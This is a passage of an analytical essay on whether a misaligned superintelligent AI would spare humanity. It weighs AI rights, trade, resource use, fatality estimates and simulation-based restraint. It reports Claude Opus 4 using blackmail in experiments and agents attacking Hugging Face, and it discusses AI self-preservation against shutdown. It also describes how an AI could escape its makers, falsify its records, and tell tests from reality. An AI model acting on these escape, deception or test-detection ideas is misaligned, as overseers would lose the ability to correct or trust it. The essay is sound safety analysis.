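Trade makes peace secure only if it is worth much more than an attack. If the AI expects 1,667 exchanges, a 0.1% suspicion is enough to make it attack. The threshold rises to 50% at 2,000 exchanges and 80% at 3,000.

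The 1,667 figure comes from a model in which an AI that attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI might keep its earnings when it attacks. Past trade would then give it no reason to keep the peace, so at every point it would need to expect at least 1,667 more exchanges.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the AI is extremely patient. If its discount factor from one exchange to the next is $\gamma$, trading forever is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, so attacking is still the dominant strategy. A 0.1% risk in each exchange that the arrangement will collapse has the same effect, even on a perfectly patient AI.

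These payoffs are only illustrative, and real trade might be worth far more, since Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements. But an AI that had won a war would also keep producing things with the resources it had seized. To choose peace, it would have to expect to achieve more by trading with people than by using all the resources itself. That depends on whether human work remains useful to it. Salib and Goldstein think it could, mainly because of comparative advantage.

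Trade could also help with the problem of growing power, provided it is still valuable to the AI after the AI has become stronger. In the earlier example, humans attacked because peace was worth at most 2.35 to them and war 3.0. Suppose peaceful trade is worth an extra 0.04 to each side in every period, and a war would end it. Humans gain directly from trade. The AI also has more to lose by fighting, so it will accept a slightly smaller share of the resources. Together these effects raise the most humans can get from peace to 3.11, so they no longer have a reason to attack.

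There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. In all these cases, though, neither group was vastly more capable than the other, so the findings are more relevant to an AI that people could still hurt than to one that far surpassed them.

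### Could rights make the AI more dangerous?

An AI with property could buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger if the AI begins with moderate power, can use its rights to become more powerful, and eventually becomes a high-power AI.

They think giving AIs rights is more likely to help than to harm. An AI that people can easily control would remain controllable even with rights, and an AI that could already overpower everyone would do as it liked regardless of the law. For an AI between these extremes, they expect war almost immediately if it has no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the war.

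This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that humans and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma. If they start in an assurance game, they might keep the peace without any new rights, and rights that made the AI stronger could then cause a war. Delay can also reduce humans' chance of winning a war, which falls from 40% to 5% in the bargaining example.

The first two conditions also seem likely to hold. Salib and Goldstein designed the proposal for AIs of moderate power, and money would help almost any such AI gain more power. Much depends, then, on the third condition. High power is hard to reach because it means having almost nothing to lose from war or gain from trade. But a superintelligent AI might reach it, and money could help it get there sooner.

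When a reader of their article asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that a key question was whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some things. Such an advantage would give people an income, but it wouldn't guarantee them much of the world's wealth or the ability to defend themselves.

Salib and Goldstein would combine AIs' rights with duties to keep AIs from becoming too powerful. The law could forbid an AI from improving itself without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require the AI to record how it used its computing power and to give regulators a copy of its weights. An AI with property and trading partners would have something to lose, so penalties could deter it. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, Salib and Goldstein would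 base the penalty on how much it helped the AI gain uncontrollable power.

They would also deny AIs some rights that people have, because an AI with a right to privacy could secretly develop new abilities, and one with a right to reproduce could quickly make enough copies to outnumber humanity. They leave open whether AIs should have political rights, but Goldstein goes further on his own and proposes citizenship.

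These duties would work only if people could detect violations. A superintelligent AI might falsify its records or hide research inside ordinary work, so regulators would need reliable tools to detect this. Moderately capable AIs might be easier to monitor. This is another reason to slow AI progress, since regulators would have more time to improve their tools before having to use them on AIs much cleverer than humans.

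### Would humans keep their side of the agreement?

A legislature that can grant rights to AIs can also repeal them. Salib and Goldstein think that profitable trade would give humans a reason not to. The law also makes it easier for millions of people to act consistently. For example, a judge who thought an AI deserved payment would be unlikely to order the payment if the law classified the AI as property.

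They would grant the rights before any AI became moderately powerful, and possibly as soon as AIs could use them to their own benefit. Current AIs sometimes agree to foolish deals, as children might, which is why children can usually cancel their contracts. Granting rights that early would also signal that humans meant to cooperate, because they would be giving something up to do it.

Granting AIs rights early might be difficult to reverse, which Salib and Goldstein consider the best argument against doing so. They reply that if AIs tried and failed to take over, people would probably unite against them, and the AIs' rights wouldn't prevent this. This makes the proposal safer for humans but weakens the promise to AIs. An AI might reasonably worry that frightened people would cancel its rights because of something another AI had done.

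Companies would also have to accept the change. The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether they could profitably make AIs with rights. A company that spent billions on training an AI would want some of the AI's earnings. If the law let the AI keep too much, companies might stop building such systems or move to countries where AIs were still property. But an AI that kept too little might have no reason to prefer trade to war.

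Another worry is that giving an AI rights would prevent people from switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts could balance an AI's rights against human rights, as they already do when the rights of different people conflict. It concedes that an AI without rights may be easier to switch off, because there is less legal paperwork. But such an AI may also be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete it whenever they like.

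*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm. The law could therefore allow an emergency pause while requiring a fair hearing before deletion. A pause would set the AI back much less than permanent shutdown, so humans could keep some control without threatening everything it wanted to achieve. However, the AI would have to trust humans to turn it back on. It might still resist if a pause would make it miss an important deadline, or if it was so close to taking over that even a short delay could ruin its plan.

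*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger protection. An AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody could take them away. This would reassure the AI more than a right that people could easily withdraw, but it could make a dangerous AI very hard to stop. The protection is also partly a right not to be destroyed, so Salib and Goldstein's doubts about whether humans would honour such rights apply to it.

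The same paper considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept an agreement only until it no longer needed one. It answers that AIs would also want protection from one another. This could give even a very powerful AI a reason to support the law, if other AIs were strong enough to threaten it. But AIs could protect one another without including humans. Humans would benefit only if the AIs had some reason to keep them in the agreement, such as a concern that breaking promises to humans would make other AIs trust them less.

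## If humans could do it no harm, would a superintelligent AI leave them alone?

An AI with nothing to fear from people would have no reason to attack them in self-defence. But it might still want the land, materials and energy they need to live, and people who could not harm it could not stop it from taking those resources.

### What an indifferent AI would take

Soares's main reason for expecting an indifferent AI to kill people is its demand for energy, ahead of the chance that they might build it a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that plants and animals contain energy, and an AI could burn them to pursue its goal faster. The Sun offers far more. An AI could surround it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, and Earth would then freeze even if the AI never touched it. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds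 the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so there is no comparable supply nearby.

Soares argues that a superintelligent AI can take energy from both the Sun and Earth's biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the AI spends on collecting it. He is replying to the natural objection that Earth has so little energy, compared with the rest of the universe, that an AI wouldn't bother with it.

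How useful that energy would be depends on how much power the AI already has. Burning every living thing would release very roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ joules, which would supply an AI running on the 20 trillion watts humanity uses now for about 30 years, but one that had captured the Sun's whole output for only about 50 millionths of a second. Soares thinks even a small speedup could matter, because the universe is expanding and every delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach.

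An AI that gives human welfare no weight would use people's resources for any gain, however small. This differs from the everyday sense of "indifferent", in which an indifferent person usually leaves things alone. Soares also assumes that more resources would help the AI achieve its goal. That is true of an AI calculating the digits of pi, which could always use another star. It is less clear for the AI that counts sand on Boracay, which could finish without another star, although it might keep using resources to check its answer. The argument also requires that nobody else is offering the AI a reward for sparing people.

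### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano replies mostly that the AI would gain little by killing people. He guesses that it would get only a billionth to a trillionth more resources.

He expects the main drawback of sparing humans, for the AI, to be delay. An AI that built factories and power stations as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill many people incidentally. He finds this more plausible than the AI killing people by building a Dyson sphere around the sun. Keeping Earth livable might slow the AI down by about a month.

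We can check what a month is worth. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away. If it left a year later, that limit would be about one light-year shorter. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a year's delay costs the AI roughly

$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

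of the galaxies it could have reached. A month's delay costs about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

Keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that a very slight preference for their survival could be enough to save them. Christiano notes that human societies would devote much more than a trillionth of their resources to preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He suspects that most minds have messy preferences of this kind, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI had no such preferences about people.

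A slight preference could also give an AI a reason not to leave people alone. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might mildly dislike humans.

Only a patient AI would lose so little from a delay. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year would lose about 0.8% of everything it hopes to achieve if it were delayed by a month, some 500 million times as much as in the calculation above. Competition can also make a delay matter more. If several AIs are fighting over resources, a lead of a few days might decide which of them gets the most, even though the delay would barely change the total they could get. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

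### Would slight care be enough?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the research institute where he and Soares work, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI might not spare Earth even if doing so took very few resources. Leaving a hole in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the solar energy the AI could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says that Arnault would refuse.

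Christiano could agree that Arnault needs a reason to pay. But rich people give much more than $77 to causes they care about only a little, so we can't infer from the comparison what an AI that cared slightly about people would do.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, takes a view close to Christiano's. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually use, so even an extremely small motivation to do so might be enough.

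A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that someone who cares slightly about something won't necessarily give it a small share of their resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Suppose the AI would have to give up one galaxy to spare Earth. That may be only a billionth of what it will eventually own, but a galaxy contains something like a hundred billion stars. The AI would spare people only if it valued their survival more than everything it could do with those stars.

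Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, in which the AI gives up a tiny fraction of its resources however rich it is. An AI might do this if it respected the wishes of beings that already exist, rather than caring only about how the matter in the universe ends up. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another reader doubted that a superintelligence would keep this attitude, because a mind that ignored differences of scale would be worse at many other things.

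I think Greenblatt's reply is right about what kind of care would be enough, but "slight" is a rather misleading word for it. An AI that refuses to kill people even to gain a galaxy has something closer to a principle than a weak preference. Developers don't know whether training tends to produce such an AI.

Soares's argument is about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, but he also claims that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole, if it has to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build an improved version of that thing, which he counts as killing us. For example, an AI that had learned to value approving replies might fill the Earth with machines that approve of everything.

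This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would give people a future they wanted, but a weaker reason to think it would kill them. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motivation to keep people alive might boil the oceans but house people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. Either would be a terrible failure of alignment, but people in the shelter would still be alive. It is less clear whether the scanned people would have survived, and Greenblatt counts scanning as death if they would object to it even after reflection.

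An AI might also spare people because others would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt puts more weight on this than on the AI's own kindness, roughly 60% to 40%. The AI could trade with aliens it meets later, or with distant civilizations it never meets, if each side can predict what the other would do in return (known as acausal trade). Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain-states to sell to aliens. But buyers might be satisfied with the stored copies, and an AI that expected this would have no need to keep the originals alive.

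### Estimates of how many would die

Christiano and Greenblatt have both given numerical estimates on this question, and Greenblatt has changed his several times. All the estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over.

| Who gave it, and where | What would happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, replying to Soares | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, in the same discussion | More than 99% of people die | 50% |
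| | Everybody dies | 33% |
| Greenblatt, in a later edit to that comment | More than half of people die | 40% |
| | More than 99% die | 20% |
| Greenblatt, in the 2025 notes | Share of people he expects to die, on average | About 50% |
| | Everybody dies | 25% |
| Greenblatt, in a later comment on the notes | More than half die because of industrial expansion | 35% |
| | Something effectively like extinction | 25% |

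It isn't clear whether the last figure covers every cause of extinction or only industrial expansion. If it covers only industrial expansion, it is up from the 15% in the notes. Greenblatt said he was a bit less optimistic after further thought.

The numbers in Redwood Research's notes are guesses multiplied together. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. It might fail if the AIs were impatient, if they were racing each other and couldn't agree to slow down, or if they never got round to acting on such a minor priority. That gives

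$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$$

or about a 70% chance that small motivations exist and work. He raises this slightly because AIs might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. He then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead.

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the exact figures don't mean much, but his breakdown of the causes is useful. He expects industrial expansion alone to kill about 30% of people on average, and that danger would remain even if people were no threat. Most of the other deaths he expects would come from the fighting or from the AI killing people to make its hold on power more secure. On these figures, being harmless might reduce the share of people who die from about half to about a third.

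### Working for an AI that is better at everything

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it wanted their work. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could give an AI a reason to want human work even if it were better than people at every task.

They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less to do them.

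Imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at repairing its own servers. Each repair would take an hour of chip time, in which the AI could have found 100 primes. A human mechanic could do the repair without using the chip, in return for a vaccine formula that the AI can design in a tenth of an hour. The AI would then give up 10 primes instead of 100. If it got better at finding primes, an hour of chip time would yield more of them, so it would gain even more by hiring the mechanic.

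This works only if the AI is short of something that people use little of, and always has valuable uses for more of it. AI chips could meet the first condition, but people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to repair its own servers than to have people do it. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the world's power stations and let humans "starve in the dark".

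They suggest that a very powerful AI could escape the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, and that chips might then be the bottleneck again. But an AI with plenty of energy could also build more chip factories. It would keep expanding until it ran short of something else, perhaps land, raw materials or a way to get rid of waste heat without overheating the planet. People need the land, and they can't live on an overheated planet.

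Comparative advantage also implies only that the AI would gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them. It might gain even more by taking what they have. If trade with a town is worth 10 a year to the AI, and covering the town with solar panels would be worth 15, the AI does better with the panels. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky making the same point about European colonists, for whom the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more than their land. Salib and Goldstein would reply that the AI would lose a lot by seizing things by force, but it would lose little against people who can't do it any harm.

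If Soares is right that an AI could build itself better trading partners, the AI would have reason to trade with a human mechanic only if the mechanic had a comparative advantage over it and was also better value than the best machine it could build and run with the same resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive to trade would disappear if an AI became powerful enough.

### Four ways to restrain a thief

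The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. He considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

In the first situation, people can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. Suppose that an unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, buying the zinc is worth 6, and a punished theft is worth −5. The AI will buy the zinc if it expects punishment and steal it if it doesn't. People will punish a theft only if doing so would harm them less than letting it go. The AI could therefore get away with a series of thefts too small to be worth punishing. People in this situation are still dangerous to the AI, but in the other three they can't punish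 it at all.

In the second, several equally strong AIs each control a different area, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can take everything now, or it can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Let $S$ be what it gets by taking everything, $T$ what it gets in each period by skimming, and $s$ what it gets in each period after people have left. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, skimming is at least as good when

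$$\gamma \geq \frac{S - T}{S - s}$$

If $S$ is 10, $T$ is 6 and $s$ is 2, the AI will skim as long as it values the next period at least half as much as this one. If it would still get 5 after people left, instead of 2, it will skim only if it values the next period at least 80% as much. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if people can leave, and an AI strong enough to take everything they own could probably stop them.

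In the third situation, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler stands to gain from what their subjects will produce in future. If the AI takes everything this year, people will have less reason to mine zinc next year, and perhaps less equipment. A patient AI will therefore tax them instead. The formula is the same, with $T$ now the tax and $s$ what the AI can take once production has fallen.

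Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs only short-term goals to make them safer might instead produce an AI that takes everything right away.

In the last situation, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People mine only as much zinc as they need for themselves, and the AI can't steal zinc that is still in the ground. It can rob them of the little they have, which is worth 1 to it, or ignore them and do something else, which is worth 3. Or it can pay them in advance for zinc worth 6, which they will mine later. It will pay if it values the later delivery at least half as much as an immediate one. People have a reason to deliver because the AI will otherwise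 take what it can to recover the debt.

| Situation | What the AI does if the restraint works | What it needs | What the AI does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs people less than allowing it | Steals |
| People can move to a rival | Skims | Enough patience | Takes everything, and some people leave |
| People are trapped, but it will rule them for a long time | Taxes them | Enough patience | Takes everything, and production falls |
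| It has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | Enough patience to wait for delivery | Ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't credibly threaten punishment, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

The outcomes he regards as better can still be very bad. He accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and that it would then provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these increased the output it could take. The last model also leaves out the obvious possibility that an AI strong enough to rob people could make them mine more zinc by threatening to hurt them, instead of paying them.

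More importantly, the worst the AI can do in any of the four models is steal. It can't kill everyone and use their land. That limit makes sense if all it wants from people is their zinc, but Soares expects it to want the land too. Thompson's models therefore can't show whether Soares is wrong.

### Would people's work stay worth having?

In all four situations, people have something to offer because the AI wants what they produce. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote, using comparative advantage. He argues that an AI with difficult engineering problems to think about would rather leave the zinc to people.

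But an AI could also invest in replacing them. Suppose that taxing people brings it 6 in every period. For a one-time cost of 50 and the loss of one period's tax, it could replace them with machines that bring it 7 in every later period. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, taxing people is worth 60 and replacing them is worth only 13. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, taxing them is worth 600 and replacing them is worth 643.

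Patience protects people in Thompson's models because a patient AI doesn't want to ruin its future income. But once the AI can replace people, patience makes it more willing to accept a loss now in exchange for slightly better workers later. Thompson's third condition for disaster is a short-sighted AI, but in this case a far-sighted one would be more dangerous.

If land and sunlight were scarce, a superintelligent AI would gain by feeding a person only if that person were more useful to it than the computer chips the same sunlight could power. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight, and real farms use much more. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that sunlight would produce 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run about two present-day AI chips day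 and night. At present people are easily more useful than two chips, because chips can't mine zinc or repair a power station. It is hard to see how that would remain true once a superintelligence had designed good robots and built enough of them.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient and has no use for anything people own. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them in other ways, such as by polluting the planet. He says people could then bribe it to stop, but he doesn't explain what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing from them.

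People who can hurt an AI by refusing to work would lose that protection once it no longer needed their work. Salib and Goldstein mention that demand for some human work might last longer, because an AI trained on human writing might prefer that humans do certain jobs, however good its machines became. They call this speculative, and such a preference would be another case of the AI caring slightly about people.

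## What difference does it make that humans made the AI

Most of the arguments so far would apply equally to a superintelligent AI from another planet. But humans would have built this one, so they could do things to it that nobody can do to a stranger, and they could put it in situations where it can't tell what is real. As its makers, they may also have duties to it.

### What makers can do while they hold the copies

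The makers' greatest power over the AI is the choice not to build it, which they lose once they have built it. They can still choose what it can access and which computers it runs on. They can save its state and run it from that point a thousand times, changing one detail of its situation each time, and it will remember none of the earlier runs. They can also look at the numbers inside it while it works, though researchers can so far interpret only some of what they find.

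The AI has other advantages. It can read a vast amount of what people have written, including their plans for controlling AI. It can think faster than people and, with enough chips, run many copies of itself at once.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how an AI's makers could use their position while they have it. According to a summary of the relevant chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), they might seal the AI off from the world. This is hard because a computer can send radio signals by moving electrons in its processor. Even if the AI could only type "yes" or "no", it might manipulate the people reading its answers.

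Makers might also use their control over what the AI wants. Bostrom imagined an AI that values only certain secret strings of numbers, which its makers generate in advance and will destroy if it tries to seize them. The next string is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever achieve, the one after that is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that misbehaving carries a 2% risk of losing all the strings, and behaving well carries a 1% risk. An AI that misbehaves can then expect at most 98% of the maximum, however brilliant its plan. One that behaves can expect

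$$0.99 \times 0.99 = 98.01\%$$

from the next string alone, so it is slightly better off behaving.

Bostrom doubted that this would be enough. The AI might worry that its makers would make a mistake or lose power, and it might then take precautions that endangered everyone. The scheme also works only if the makers can give the AI exactly the goal they choose, and if they could reliably do that, they wouldn't have a misaligned AI.

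Most of the makers' advantages depend on controlling the copies of the AI. If one copy escapes, they can still experiment on the others and may learn a good deal about what the escaped one will do. But what they learn becomes less useful as that copy changes itself. Inspection probably gets harder too, as the AI's reasoning becomes more complicated. The AI's advantages in speed and numbers grow with every chip it acquires, and it won't forget what it has read about people.

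### A story in which humans are the ones being simulated

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts humans in the AI's position. The short story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second. After a month and a half, the changes have formed a picture of 4,194,304 bits. Another picture arrives ten years later, then more. They are frames of a video from a universe with different physics, and physicists work out much of that physics from the first few. Thousands of years later, people realize that some slow creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". They also conclude that their universe is a simulation running on a computer in the creatures' world.

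The creatures don't threaten anyone, but the humans think it is dangerous for them to have so much power and so little intelligence. The humans pretend to be stupid while they plan their escape. They persuade the creatures to connect them to the creatures' internet, then trick someone into mixing the contents of vials that came in the mail. The mixture produces tiny machines that the humans control. All this takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the humans.

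The story makes it easy to see why an AI might want to escape from makers who meant it no harm. The chance $w$ that the creatures would shut the simulation down may be small, but they are able to do it, and humans would lose everything. The story also shows that having made something gives you little protection from it if you don't understand it. It is much less useful for judging how likely such an escape is, because several of its assumptions favour the humans.

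They think about 60 billion times faster than their makers. If they thought only a thousand times faster, three days would give them about eight years, long enough to plan carefully but not to repeat the history of science many times over. The makers could also remove the advantage by pausing the computer, if they had any reason to.

The humans in the story are extraordinarily united. A crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth while almost everyone else is frozen. Over the ages, a hundred million people serve in that crew, and nobody ever warns the creatures. Copies of an AI that shared a goal might find such unity easier than humans would, but at least one agent in the group that attacked Hugging Face refused to take part.

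They also learn an enormous amount from very little data, which was Yudkowsky's main point. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. Each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so four million bits could in principle rule out a great many. But a video of someone holding a rock may fit many accounts of how that creature evolved, and no amount of intelligence would pick out the right one without more evidence. The assumption that they can learn so much from so little matters less for a real AI, which could read about its makers.

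Finally, the creatures are careless. They run the simulation but don't notice a conspiracy inside it, and they connect it to their internet within about half an hour of their own time. Real developers have connected their models to the internet too, but they have seen earlier models misbehave and have some idea what to look for.

### Could doubt restrain an AI?

An AI might be less certain than the people in the story about what kind of world it is in. Developers test their models in many invented situations, so an AI that saw a chance to seize power might suspect that it was another test. Bostrom called one version of this idea "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on his book, describes it as an AI behaving well because it thinks it may be in a simulation and wants the simulators to reward it.

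If makers delete any AI that attacks during a test, a chance that it is being tested has the same effect on the AI's decision as a chance that its attack will fail. In Saklakov's main example, the AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each step. If fighting itself causes the AI no losses, attacking is better than waiting only if the attack is more than 51% likely to succeed. An AI certain of winning a real fight would hold back if it thought a test was more than 49% likely. If it expected people to shut it down in the next step anyway, it would hold back only if it thought a test was at least 99% likely.

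It may be very hard to keep a superintelligent AI this uncertain. *distinguishing test from training* argues that reality would be the first place the AI had seen that was large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from. The AI could check whether it was in reality by making clever trades on a stock market and seeing whether a billion human trades responded, or by attempting a calculation that needs far more computing power than its makers could give a simulation.

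The makers could try to defeat these checks by tampering with the AI's mind, for example by giving it false memories of doing the calculation. But the AI will only doubt its memories if it knows its makers do this, and then it has good reason to protect its thoughts from them. According to the essay, anyone who understood a mind well enough to keep fooling it could probably use the same knowledge to build an AI they didn't need to fool.

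These objections are strong reasons to doubt that today's technology could keep a superintelligence unsure about what is real. They are weaker for a less capable AI that sees only text, because its makers only need to leave it unsure whether a particular email is real, rather than simulate a whole world.

Christiano had much more powerful simulators in mind. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he suggested that humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and give resources to those that behave kindly. David Matolcsi (2024) turned a similar idea into a detailed proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*:

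1. Some civilizations like ours succeed in building an aligned superintelligence and go on to settle much of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of young civilizations in which a misaligned AI takes over.
3. If the simulated AI leaves people alive and free, and changes its own code so that it always will, they give it ten planets in the real universe.
4. An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations.
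5. Sparing people would lose it one planet if its world is real and gain it ten if it is simulated, so it should spare them if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above one in eleven.

Let $p$ be the chance that a civilization succeeds, and $n$ the number of simulations that each successful one runs. The chance that an AI which has just taken over is in a simulation is then

$$\frac{pn}{pn + (1-p)}$$

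If only 1% of civilizations succeed but each runs a thousand simulations, the chance is 91%.

Matolcsi's proposal tries to get around the problem that a superintelligence would see through a simulation. The AI has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to find out which world it is in, and trying to find out counts as failing. Matolcsi also avoids threats, partly for moral reasons and partly because an AI might refuse to give in to them. Even an AI that failed would normally get a server to run on.

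Matolcsi quotes several objections from Soares, including that humanity's chance of success may be tiny. If it depended on 75 coin flips all landing the right way, Soares thought, the survivors could barely secure a single star for the losers. His estimate is reasonable, since there are about 15 billion galaxies within reach, with perhaps a hundred billion stars each, and the chance of winning 75 coin flips is about one in 38 billion trillion. Even if the survivors offered every star they had, an AI could expect to gain only about a twenty-fifth of a star. Matolcsi replies that our chances aren't nearly that bad, and that what matters is how often civilizations like ours succeed, even if ours is already likely to fail.

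If sparing people delays the AI by a month, it loses about one part in 60 billion of what it could have had. To make up for this at a 1% chance of success, the survivors would need to give the AI about one part in 600 million of everything they owned. Matolcsi thinks people could easily be generous enough to give close to a ten-millionth, which would be enough even if only about one civilization in 6,000 succeeded.

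Soares also doubted that survivors would choose to use their resources this way. Readers of the proposal raised the same doubt, arguing that nobody alive now can bind people in the distant future, who will already be safe. One compared it to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Another pointed out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which AIs do well by ignoring humans. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for simulations than the survivors would.

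The argument therefore gives an AI a slight reason to spare people, which may be enough if sparing them takes very little. Matolcsi accepts that this reason wouldn't stop an AI from killing many people during a takeover, when speed could decide whether it won. He also accepts that an AI might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it had never seen.

### Present models and tests

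Language models can already recognize many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and records of AI work, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Humans scored 0.92.

There is some evidence that suspecting a test restrains models. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that suspicion made the difference. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognize tests, its behaviour got somewhat worse in some cases.

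This is a problem for makers who rely on tests to predict what a model will do in real use. They could tell the model that every situation is a test, but that might make it more reckless if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and they attacked a real company anyway. Doubt about whether a situation is a test restrains an AI only if it expects the testers to disapprove and cares how they will respond.

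### What makers owe to what they make

In the arguments so far, an AI's welfare has mattered only because of how the AI might act. But some future AI might have experiences or interests that matter for their own sake. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that an AI with the same psychological and social capacities as a person would deserve the same moral consideration. They thought its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because the makers would be responsible for its existence and, largely, for whether its life went well.

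In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argued that because people design robots and choose their goals, they should build only robots to which they owe nothing. For example, a manufacturer could back up a robot's memory and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person from a fire instead of the robot. She also worried that treating machines as people would use up time and care that humans need, and let manufacturers avoid responsibility for what their products do.

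On both views, making something with the moral claims of a person would be a serious matter, and Bryson's advice is a good way to avoid the duties that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe. But the advice works only if makers know what they are making. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an AI has experiences, so makers might not realize that they owe a great deal to something they created.

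Makers could also try to build an AI that is happy to serve them and doesn't mind being switched off. That would remove much of the danger humans pose to it. In a 2020 chapter, Schwitzgebel and Garza objected to designing an AI this way if it has the moral status of a person. They imagined a conscious space probe built to delight in diving to its destruction in the Sun, and argued that such a being should have a proper sense of its own worth. But an AI that valued its own life would have another reason to resist shutdown, so following their advice could make it more dangerous.

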